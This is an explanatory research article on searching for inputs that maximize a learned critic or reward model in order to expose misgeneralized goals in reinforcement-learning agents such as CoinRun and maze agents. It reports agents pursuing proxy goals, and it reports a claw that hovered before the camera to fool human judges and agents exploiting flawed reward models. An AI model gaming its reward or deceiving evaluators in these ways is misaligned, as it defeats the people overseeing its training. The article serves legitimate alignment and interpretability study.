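# Optimizing inputs against learned value functions to expose misgeneralized goals

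## Value functions, reward models and misgeneralized goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game where the only reward comes from touching a coin at the far end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

They found this out by moving the coin, which they did because they had a good guess about what the agent might have learned instead. With a more complicated system nobody may have that guess, so it would be useful to read the goal off the agent directly. Many trained agents contain a network that might help, because it takes in a situation and returns a single number that estimates how well things are going. One can search for the input that makes this number as large as possible, and it would be reassuring if that input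 showed a coin rather than a bare wall at the end of a level. Researchers call this input optimization or activation maximization, and they have tried it on game-playing agents and on the networks that score a language model's answers.

### The rules of CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with stationary buzzsaws, pacing enemies and chasms in between. A level ends when the character touches a hazard and dies, when it reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only the coin gives a reward (10 points in the version that Langosco and colleagues used). At each step the agent sees only a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on its character, so the coin doesn't come into view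 until near the end.

Each CoinRun level is procedurally generated, meaning that a program builds it from a random seed. The seed determines the number of sections, their length and height, and where the crates and hazards go. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues later included CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The 2018 experiments painted the character's velocity into the upper left corner of the image as two small shaded squares. The Procgen version leaves these squares out, which matters to anyone who wants to synthesize CoinRun images.

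The levels are randomized to stop agents from memorizing them. In the 2018 experiments, the better of two network designs, trained on a fixed set of 500 levels, completed 99% of those levels but only 80% of new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, it completed about 98% of both training levels and new ones. Varied layouts therefore do teach agents to run and jump in unfamiliar places, but the generator varies nearly everything except the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, and in all of them the coin sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so the agent couldn't learn from its rewards whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

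### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$ (for CoinRun one can take the image on the screen as the state), the agent picks an action, and a reward $r_t$ comes back, which is just a number. The policy is the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return that one can expect from there:

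$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The average covers whatever the policy might do next, so a value function is always specific to one policy. For example, the same position has a higher value for a good player than for a bad one.

In CoinRun the sum has at most one nonzero term. The discount factor is usually 0.999, and a near-perfect agent needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level, depending on its difficulty. If the coin gives a reward of 10 and success is certain, the value at the start of a level is therefore between about 9.5 and 6.1, and it rises towards 10 as the character approaches the coin. A correct value function would be highest when the character is about to touch the coin with nothing in the way.

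A learned value function is a neural network fitted to the returns that the agent collected. Those returns provide some check on its estimates for states in the training distribution, the range of states that came up in training. The network also produces estimates for out-of-distribution inputs, but no returns have corrected these. This causes much of the trouble with input optimization, because nothing keeps an unrestricted search within the training distribution.

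### Actor, critic and PPO

The agents in question have two outputs. The actor is the policy and chooses actions. The critic is the learned value function, and its job is to help train the actor. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the training method behind the CoinRun agents, usually shortened to PPO. It goes round a loop. The current actor plays for a fixed number of steps. For each step the algorithm works out how much better or worse things went than the critic had estimated,

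$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

and adds up these surprises over the following steps, with decreasing weight, to get an estimate of the action's advantage. The algorithm then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It also clips the update: once an action's probability has moved by about 20% from where it stood when the data came in, the objective gives no further credit for moving it in the favoured direction. Meanwhile the critic learns by ordinary regression, with the squared difference between its estimate and a target computed from the observed rewards as its error.

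After training, the agent uses only the actor to choose its actions. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, the actor and critic share an image-processing network, so they have a lot in common, but the state the critic values most doesn't necessarily show what the actor pursues. In CoinRun, the two favoured slightly different things.

### Reward models

In a game the reward comes from the rules. For tasks where nobody can write the rule down, engineers train a second network to supply it. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. A network $\hat r$ then learned to assign rewards that would explain those choices. Under their model, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

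$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{\exp\sum\hat r_1}{\exp\sum\hat r_1+\exp\sum\hat r_2},$$

where each sum runs over the steps of a clip. The agent trained on $\hat r$ as if it were the game's own score. Such a network is a reward model. Only differences count in the formula: for clips of equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction at all. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, then, and it makes sense to ask which input scores highest but not whether a score of, say, 7 is good.

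Reward models and value functions are easy to confuse because both take in a situation and return a number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a value function as estimating "How much reward remains from here?" For a language model, the value function scores a half-written answer, while the usual reward model grades the finished one. In CoinRun, a perfect reward model would give reward only when the agent touches the coin, whereas the value rises all the way along the level. The reward model defines what the agent is rewarded for, and the value function is learned during training as an estimate of how much reward this particular agent will collect. If a reward model misrepresents what people want, the agent will learn from that error, but a value function can be wrong even when the reward is exactly right.

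Whether a value function or a reward model is available depends on the system. PPO for language models needs a value function, which is usually another large language model and so takes a lot of memory. Lambert notes that simpler methods adopted later are appealing partly because they don't need one. For many language models, then, a reward model is the only scoring network available to search.

### Misgeneralized goals

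Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent trained on a reward $R$ collects little of it in a changed environment. The agent still acts capably, but it appears to be optimizing a different reward $R'$. This other reward is a proxy goal, which agreed with the intended goal throughout training but differs from it in the new environment. To make "acting capably" precise, they compare the hypothesis that the agent was pursuing some reward function with the hypothesis that it was following an arbitrary rule with no aim. The behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization if the first hypothesis makes it more probable and the reward is low. The calculation works in a small grid world but quickly becomes intractable in much larger environments, so in practice people judge by watching the agent.

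Agents can fail in new environments because they lose their capabilities or because they pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent lost its capabilities and got stuck near the top of the map. When it was paired with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still navigated the obstacles skilfully, but it pursued the wrong goal, following the bot and losing reward at sphere after sphere. The second failure lost more reward, because an agent that stands still doesn't collect penalties.

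A badly specified reward is a different problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw trained with human feedback to grab a ball. It learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked as if it were grabbing the ball, and the human judges rewarded it. That agent scored well on the reward it was given. The CoinRun agent's reward was correctly specified, but the agent scores badly on it once the coin has moved.

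Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that plans with a learned model that predicts the outcomes of its actions and a learned reward model that rates those outcomes. Better predictions should make the agent less clumsy in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically off, better predictions make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. This is a good reason to inspect the reward model separately, which is the aim of input optimization.

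Both definitions are about behaviour, and Shah and colleagues say that theirs doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. But the method searches through a critic or a reward model, so it can only find a goal that the network has in some form.

### The search as a formula

The technique comes from work on image classifiers. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced it in 2009 as activation maximization. One takes a trained network, freezes its weights, starts from a random image, and repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction increases the output of a chosen unit. It is ordinary neural network training with the roles swapped, so that the input changes and the weights stay put. According to *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey, the first demonstrations used small networks trained on handwritten digits, and others later applied the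 method to the output layers of large image classifiers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote the best-known account in 2017, under the name feature visualization. Put a value in place of the classifier's unit, and the search becomes

$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s\in S}\;\bigl[V(s)-\lambda\,P(s)\bigr],$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs to search, $P(s)$ is a penalty for implausible inputs, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The result $s^{*}$ is the maximal-value input. With gradients, each step adds a small multiple of $\partial(V-\lambda P)/\partial s$ to the current input. The function has many local peaks, so the answer can depend on where the search starts. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) already complained that the 2009 method needed careful initialization, and that it gave no information about which changes to the image would leave the output the same.

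The best input can be found by hand when the unit just computes a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of the input. Without a limit on $x$ there is no maximum, since doubling the input doubles the output. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) therefore fixes the length of the input vector at one, and the best input is then $w/\lVert w\rVert$, a picture of the weights. A deep network has no such simple solution, and limiting the input's length isn't enough to produce a recognizable image. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns can push an activation very high without looking like anything. A CoinRun image consists of 12,288 numbers, and almost every setting of them is noise that the game could never draw. A noise input with a very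 high score is called a fooling example.

The result depends heavily on $P$. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that researchers working on classifiers had tried blurring the image, penalizing large pixel values, penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, randomly shifting the image during the search, and pulling small patches towards patches of real photographs. When $\lambda$ is zero, the search can return noise. When $\lambda$ is very large, it returns the most ordinary image possible, whatever the network computes. At values in between, the penalty produces some of what appears in the picture, and it can be hard to say which part.

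Restricting the set $S$ can do the same job more bluntly, since leaving an input out of $S$ amounts to giving it an infinite penalty. One can search all possible pixel images, only the images that a generator network (one trained to produce plausible observations) can draw, only recorded frames, only levels that the game can build, or strings of text. Recorded frames are always realistic, but they can leave the cause of a response unclear. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch activated the unit. Frames from CoinRun's training levels have the same problem with the coin and the end wall. An input built from scratch could in principle show one without the other. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*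 (2025) repeats this standard argument for optimization, that it separates what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause.

The formula also leaves open which output to maximize. $V$ is the natural first choice for an actor-critic agent, but one could also maximize a reward model's score, the actor's probability of moving right, or the activity of a single inner unit. Results are easier to interpret for a classifier because its outputs are labeled. If maximizing the "dog" unit produces a blur with ears, one knows the image was supposed to show a dog. A value output has no such label, so a strange image is harder to judge, because it may show a strange goal or a failed search.

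## CoinRun and other agents known to pursue the wrong goal

Testing whether an input search works requires agents whose goals are already known from their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained several, each on a simple game, and then changed the game so that the intended goal and a likely proxy goal required different actions. Other researchers have repeated their experiments and added new ones. A search of these agents' value functions should find the goals that their behaviour shows, though some goals are much easier to depict than others.

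### CoinRun with the coin moved

When the coin had moved, the CoinRun agent still got past the hazards competently but mostly ignored the coin. An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent touched the visible coin slightly more often than that, so the coin may have had some small influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that had a memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. A search that identified the coin as the main goal of either agent would be wrong.

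Langosco and colleagues also trained several agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it, and larger shares helped more. They separately counted how often each agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels, so they wouldn't mistake bad play for a wrong goal.

It is surprising that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels has such a large effect, because an agent that ignores the coin still collects the full reward on the other 98%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when distinguishing levels (those where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour) are rare enough, an agent can pursue the proxy and still be close to optimal on average. Apparently 2% wasn't rare enough for that to happen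 in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues placed the random coins only in the last fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent still collected coins anywhere in a level.

These extra agents make good controls because they play the same game with the same kind of network, but only some pursue the coin. A working search should therefore return different pictures for the two groups.

It is less clear what the original agent pursues instead of the coin. "Move right", "reach the end of the level" and "go to the tall wall" would all produce the same behaviour on normal levels. Langosco and colleagues favour "move right", mainly because the agent kept going when they let it pass through the end wall.

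### Cheese in a corner and a yellow line

In the Procgen game Maze, a mouse must find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they later placed the cheese randomly, the mouse ignored it and went to the top right corner. The agent had again learned to pursue a position instead of an object, but here the position is a fixed place in the image.

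A little variation helped less than it had in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right of the maze and made that region larger from one agent to the next. Agents trained with larger regions got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly. So no fixed amount of variety makes an agent learn the intended goal, and one can't rule out a proxy just because some training levels contradicted it.

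Another version of Maze removed position as a clue. The mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. At test time the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the mouse had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Neither choice is obviously right, so this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

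The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks, because in many trials the agent couldn't see the red line and so wasn't choosing between it and the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found this when they tried to reproduce the result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game draws each frame at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. Objects that survived were between one and four pixels in size.

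### The same training, different goals

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a cleaner version of the maze, which was always 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends. Both objects stayed visible and came in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents now went for the line, while others still went for the gem. Both groups navigated the maze competently. Agents with identical training procedures had learned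 different goals, and their performance during training would not have revealed the difference.

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. Only an agent that relies on the green grid will also react to a green line. On this account, the apparent preference for shape was often a preference for one colour channel.

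To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Their choice between the lines also explained a good part of their choice between the red line and the yellow gem (an $R^2$ of 0.56, where 1 would mean that one choice fully predicts the other). But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as colour channels. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the target. They expected no ambiguity, but these agents also split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, which the researchers couldn't explain.

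Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

An input optimized for maximal value shows what only one trained network values, and another network trained the same way with a different seed may have a different goal. The input can also mislead a reader even when it is correct. If an agent finds yellow lines through the green channel, a search might well return a patch of green, and someone who knew only that the agent had trained on yellow lines could easily think the search had failed.

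More recently, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, most of them on two objects in succession and the rest on one, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and agents still valued features of their first target after training on the second. They trained only one agent per training sequence, so they couldn't measure the effect of the seed directly. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Using a single score per object for each agent, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for about 90% of held-out pairs. This suggests that an agent often behaves as if it had a favourite object, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to search for it.

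### Keys, shields and following the wrong partner

The proxies so far have been a place, a direction or a colour, but an agent can also learn to pursue something that is useful only as a means. Langosco and colleagues built a maze game called Keys and Chests, in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck and collecting every key was a good strategy.

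At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because picking up keys happens more often than opening chests and is therefore easier to learn from.

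A learned reward can contain a similar mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that Ibarz and others trained in 2018 on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with a reward model in place of the game's score. The character has to use a ladder to get a key that it needs to finish the level. The reward model rewarded being at the top of the ladder as an end in itself, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The agent did what its reward model rewarded, so one would search for the error in the reward model.

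Shah and colleagues made a similar agent without using Procgen. In their Monster Gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of only 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the monsters were often all gone after the early part, but the agent kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes. It didn't ignore apples completely, and its goal seemed to lie somewhere between "collect apples, and shields when there are monsters" and "always prefer shields".

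Agents may commonly pursue a mixture of goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that it was often impossible to explain which one an agent chose. The single input that maximizes a learned value function can reveal at most one of the goals in a mixture.

The agent that follows a partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order is a different kind of case, because Shah and colleagues didn't build it to go wrong. Other researchers had created it to study how agents learn from one another. They trained it to predict where its partner was but never rewarded it for following. With the misleading partner, it did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its observations included its last reward, which it could have used to detect its mistake, but it kept following.

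Shah and colleagues also describe a case with no reward. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten examples of asking for the values of two unknown variables and then working out a sum. When they gave it "6 + 2", it output "What's 6?" before the answer, as though it had to include at least one question. Nobody had trained a value function or a reward model for this task, so input optimization as described here would have no function to optimize against.

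### When does behaviour count as having a goal?

In all these examples, a person watched the agent and decided what it was after. Langosco and colleagues adapted their more exact test, which compares a goal-seeking explanation of the behaviour with an aimless one, from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a system went through. The system is either an agent pursuing some reward $R$ or a device $d$, a fixed rule with no aim. Since nobody knows in advance which reward or which rule is the right one, each explanation averages over many candidates:

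$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are priors, meaning how plausible each reward or rule was before anyone saw the behaviour. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}})$. Goal misgeneralization requires $p_{\text{agt}}$ to be larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average while the reward is low. The same calculation can identify the agent's goal, because the probability of a reward $R$ given the behaviour is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. In a small enough environment, this would provide a reference answer for checking the results of an input search.

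Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a 20-by-20 grid world. The agent's possible goals were the squares it could reach. A device could see only the type of square ahead of it and the direction of its last move. The researchers scripted four kinds of behaviour and calculated how surprising each would be if it came from an agent and if it came from a device. A lower number means a better explanation.

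| Scripted behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula correctly classifies the behaviour with the wrong goal as goal-directed and the lost wanderer as a device, but these were clear cases that the researchers had written by hand. The test shows that the definition can separate a wrong goal from a lost capability, but not how it would handle the messier behaviour of a trained network.

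The definition is intractable in large environments and needs a sensible prior over rewards, which Langosco and colleagues admit is hard to choose. They also say that it doesn't fit systems made of several agents well. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They require that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training, because otherwise the failure is one of capability.

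*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids the prior over rewards by starting from one suspected goal, such as getting the cheese. The method finds the most random policy that achieves each level of success at that goal, then takes the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour and measures how well it does so. This suits the situation after an input search quite well, when a picture has suggested a goal that needs to be tested against behaviour. Oddly, an agent that reliably avoids the cheese can also count as goal-directed with respect to it.

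The choice of devices matters as much as the choice of rewards. Orseau and colleagues studied a system that went straight ahead and turned whenever it faced a wall. A simple reactive rule explained its path far better than a goal of avoiding walls, and their method put the probability that it was a device at almost 1. In CoinRun, "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" sounds a lot like such a rule. But a rule that works from raw pixels and gets past moving enemies would be far more complicated, which counts in favour of calling the CoinRun agent goal-directed. This remains a judgement, because nobody has done the calculation for CoinRun.

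### Which of these goals could appear in a picture?

An input search usually returns one still image. For some of these agents, that image could show the wrong goal clearly if it contains the proxy without the intended goal next to it. An image of the mouse in the top right corner with the cheese would not show whether the agent had learned to pursue the corner or the cheese.

| Agent | Apparent goal | Kind of proxy | Could a single still image show it? |
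|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Move right | Direction | No |
| Maze with cheese | Top right corner | Place | Yes, with the mouse in the corner and the cheese elsewhere or missing |
| Maze with yellow line | Yellow, or one colour channel | Visual feature | Yes, if the colour appears without the line's shape |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | Instrumental object | Yes, if there are keys but no chests left to open |
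| Monster Gridworld | Collect shields | Instrumental object | Yes, if there are shields but no monsters |
| Coloured spheres | Follow the partner | Another agent's movement | Hardly; it could show the two close together, but not that one is following the other |

Keys and shields need the most careful interpretation. Even an agent with the right goal should value a key when there is a locked chest nearby, so a picture full of keys and chests would fit both the right goal and the wrong one.

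CoinRun is the best-known case, but it is the least suited to being shown in a single image. The formal definition covers "move right" because it lets a reward depend on the states before and after an action, so every step to the right can be rewarded. A single frame contains only one of those states. A frame with the character at the far right of a level fits "move right", "reach the end" and "touch the wall" equally well. The velocity squares in the 2018 version of the game would at least show that the character was moving right, but Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version, which lacks them.

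## What a highest-valued state can say about a goal

Suppose a search for the CoinRun critic's highest-valued state returns an image of the character next to a coin, with the end wall behind it. The image alone doesn't show that the agent pursues coins, because the wall may have raised the score while the coin contributed nothing. The state may also score highly because success is nearly certain there, in which case the score reflects the agent's chance of success more than its goal. Even if the critic does respond to coins, the actor chooses the actions, and it may not head for the states the critic rates highest.

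### A coin that always comes with a wall

Consider a toy critic that responds to only two features of an image. Let $\text{coin}$ be 1 when a coin is visible and 0 when it isn't, define $\text{wall}$ in the same way, and let

$$V=0.3+a\cdot\text{coin}+b\cdot\text{wall}.$$

In training the coin and the wall always appear together, and the returns average 0.7 when both are in view and 0.3 when neither is. Any network with $a+b=0.4$ fits these averages perfectly. Here are four such networks and their values for each combination of features:

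| $(a,b)$ | Coin and wall | Coin only | Wall only | Neither | Highest-valued combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Coin, with or without the wall |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Coin and wall |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Wall, with or without the coin |
| (0.6, −0.2) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Coin only |

If the search is limited to images that could occur in training, every candidate contains both features or neither. The search then returns the coin with the wall for all four networks, even for (0, 0.4), whose output doesn't depend on coins.

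If the search may combine the features freely, the two networks give different results. The network (0.6, −0.2) scores highest on a coin without a wall. For (0.4, 0) the wall makes no difference, so the result depends on where the search starts, and a slight penalty for unusual images would favour the familiar combination. Training included no returns for a coin or a wall alone, so the networks' values for these cases were never tested. The value of 0.9 for a lone coin is higher than either average in the training data, and it comes from a negative weight on walls that did no harm in training.

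Which of these networks training produces depends partly on chance. The two features are always equal, so gradient descent on this toy critic changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount at every step and preserves the initial difference between them. This is one way agents that differ only in their random seed, like those in the coloured mazes, could end up preferring different objects.

A comparison between two values is more informative here than the maximum. Take an image with only a coin and subtract the value of an image with neither feature:

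$$V(\text{coin only})-V(\text{neither})=(0.3+a)-0.3=a.$$

The four networks give 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.6. An image of a lone coin is still outside the training distribution, but only one thing changed between the two images, so there is little doubt about what caused the difference.

Real networks can also respond to combinations of features. If the formula has an extra term $c\cdot\text{coin}\cdot\text{wall}$, training fixes only the sum $a+b+c$. In a network with $c=0.4$ and $a=b=0$, adding a coin raises the value by 0.4 when a wall is in view but has no effect in an empty scene. Concluding that a network ignores coins therefore requires testing the effect of a coin both with and without a wall.

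Langosco and colleagues compare this kind of ambiguity to one that Amin and Singh described in 2016, in work on inferring a reward function from behaviour. Two rewards can look the same because nobody has yet observed a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. The coin and the wall are an example, and can be distinguished using new levels. Amin and Singh also described a second kind of ambiguity, which arises because some changes to a reward, such as rescaling it, don't affect how policies compare.

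### Value mixes reward with expectation

Even a critic that responds to the right object doesn't report only how good that object is. In CoinRun, if the agent will reach the coin with probability $p$ after $t$ steps, the value is

$$V=p\cdot\gamma^{t}\cdot 10.$$

Suppose a coin is always worth 10 points and $\gamma=0.999$. A coin 10 steps away with nothing in between gives a value of 9.90, and an equally safe coin 200 steps away gives 8.19. If the coin is 10 steps away but behind a buzzsaw that kills the agent 30% of the time, the value is 6.93.

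Danger affects the value much more than distance does in this formula. When success is nearly certain, a drop of one percentage point in its probability lowers the value about as much as ten extra steps, and the buzzsaw lowers it as much as more than 350 extra steps. A search for the highest value should therefore favour images without hazards. Someone who saw only the result might think the agent's goal was to avoid enemies, when enemies matter to it only because they can stop it from reaching the coin.

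A high score for the same state can be right for a critic and wrong for a reward model. A critic for Montezuma's Revenge should give a high value to the top of the ladder, since the key is now within reach. The reward model that kept an agent on the top rung was wrong to score it highly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains that the learned rewards in that experiment tended to reward the agent when a true reward was still only approaching. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and the reward model kept rewarding it although the game did not. The paper treats this as a separate error, since the reward model seems to have rewarded almost catching the suspect.

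In principle, one can recover the reward from a value function by comparing consecutive states. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, rearrange the standard equation for $Q$ to get

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S')]=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(S',A')],$$

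where $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action. When the outcome of each step is certain, the right-hand side becomes $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$. Ten steps from a safe coin this is $9.900-0.999\times 9.910$, or zero, and it stays at zero until the step that touches the coin, where it jumps to 10. This calculation finds the moment of reward, which a single high value can't do. But it needs pairs of states that really follow one another, and a search that draws one still image doesn't supply them.

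Estimating how much time is left also leads critics to use odd features. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes two levels of the Procgen game Ninja whose opening scenes differ only in appearance, and in both the agent should move right. A standard agent finished one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the correct starting values would be about 9.76 and 9.51. The agent's critic also gave the shorter level the higher value, although nothing useful in the scene showed how long the level was. The shorter level had a black background and the longer one a blue background, and a critic can learn to use such colours as a cue. An image optimized for value could then have a black background only because the shorter level had one.

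This agent had trained on only 200 levels. Its value estimate rose almost linearly as it moved through a level, as if it had memorized the number of steps left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend, so the problem is probably less serious for the CoinRun agents, which trained on 100,000. However, when Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels, those trained on more levels played better on new ones but had larger value errors at the end of training.

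### Moving the peak without changing the best behaviour

Designers sometimes add rewards for progress to help an agent learn faster, but this can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

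Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards safely. One chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, one adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. If the potential is higher near the goal, riding towards the goal earns a bonus and riding away loses it again, so circling no longer pays. Over a whole episode almost all of these terms cancel:

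$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=-\Phi(s_0),$$

provided that the potential is zero where the episode ends. The total depends only on the starting state and not on anything the agent does. Every policy's value therefore changes from $V(s)$ to $V(s)-\Phi(s)$. The values $Q(s,a)$ of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is safe in this way without further assumptions about the environment.

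Shaping a reward with a potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged but can change which state has the highest value. Suppose the CoinRun reward is shaped with a potential of −5 whenever the character stands on a crate and 0 otherwise. The agent then loses just under 5 points when it climbs onto a crate, gains 0.005 for each step it stays there, and gains 5 when it steps off. With discounting, these add up to exactly zero, so the best policy is still to run for the coin. But if the value of standing on a certain crate was 8 before, it is now 13, which is higher than the 10 for being about to touch the coin. A search for the highest-valued state would return a picture of a crate, even though crates are no more useful to the agent than before and the value rose only because the agent will get its 5 points back when it steps off.

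A suitable potential $\Phi$ can put the peak almost anywhere or remove it. Klassen points out that setting $\Phi$ equal to the optimal value function makes the new optimal values zero everywhere. This would make learning easy, but a search for the highest-valued state would find no peak.

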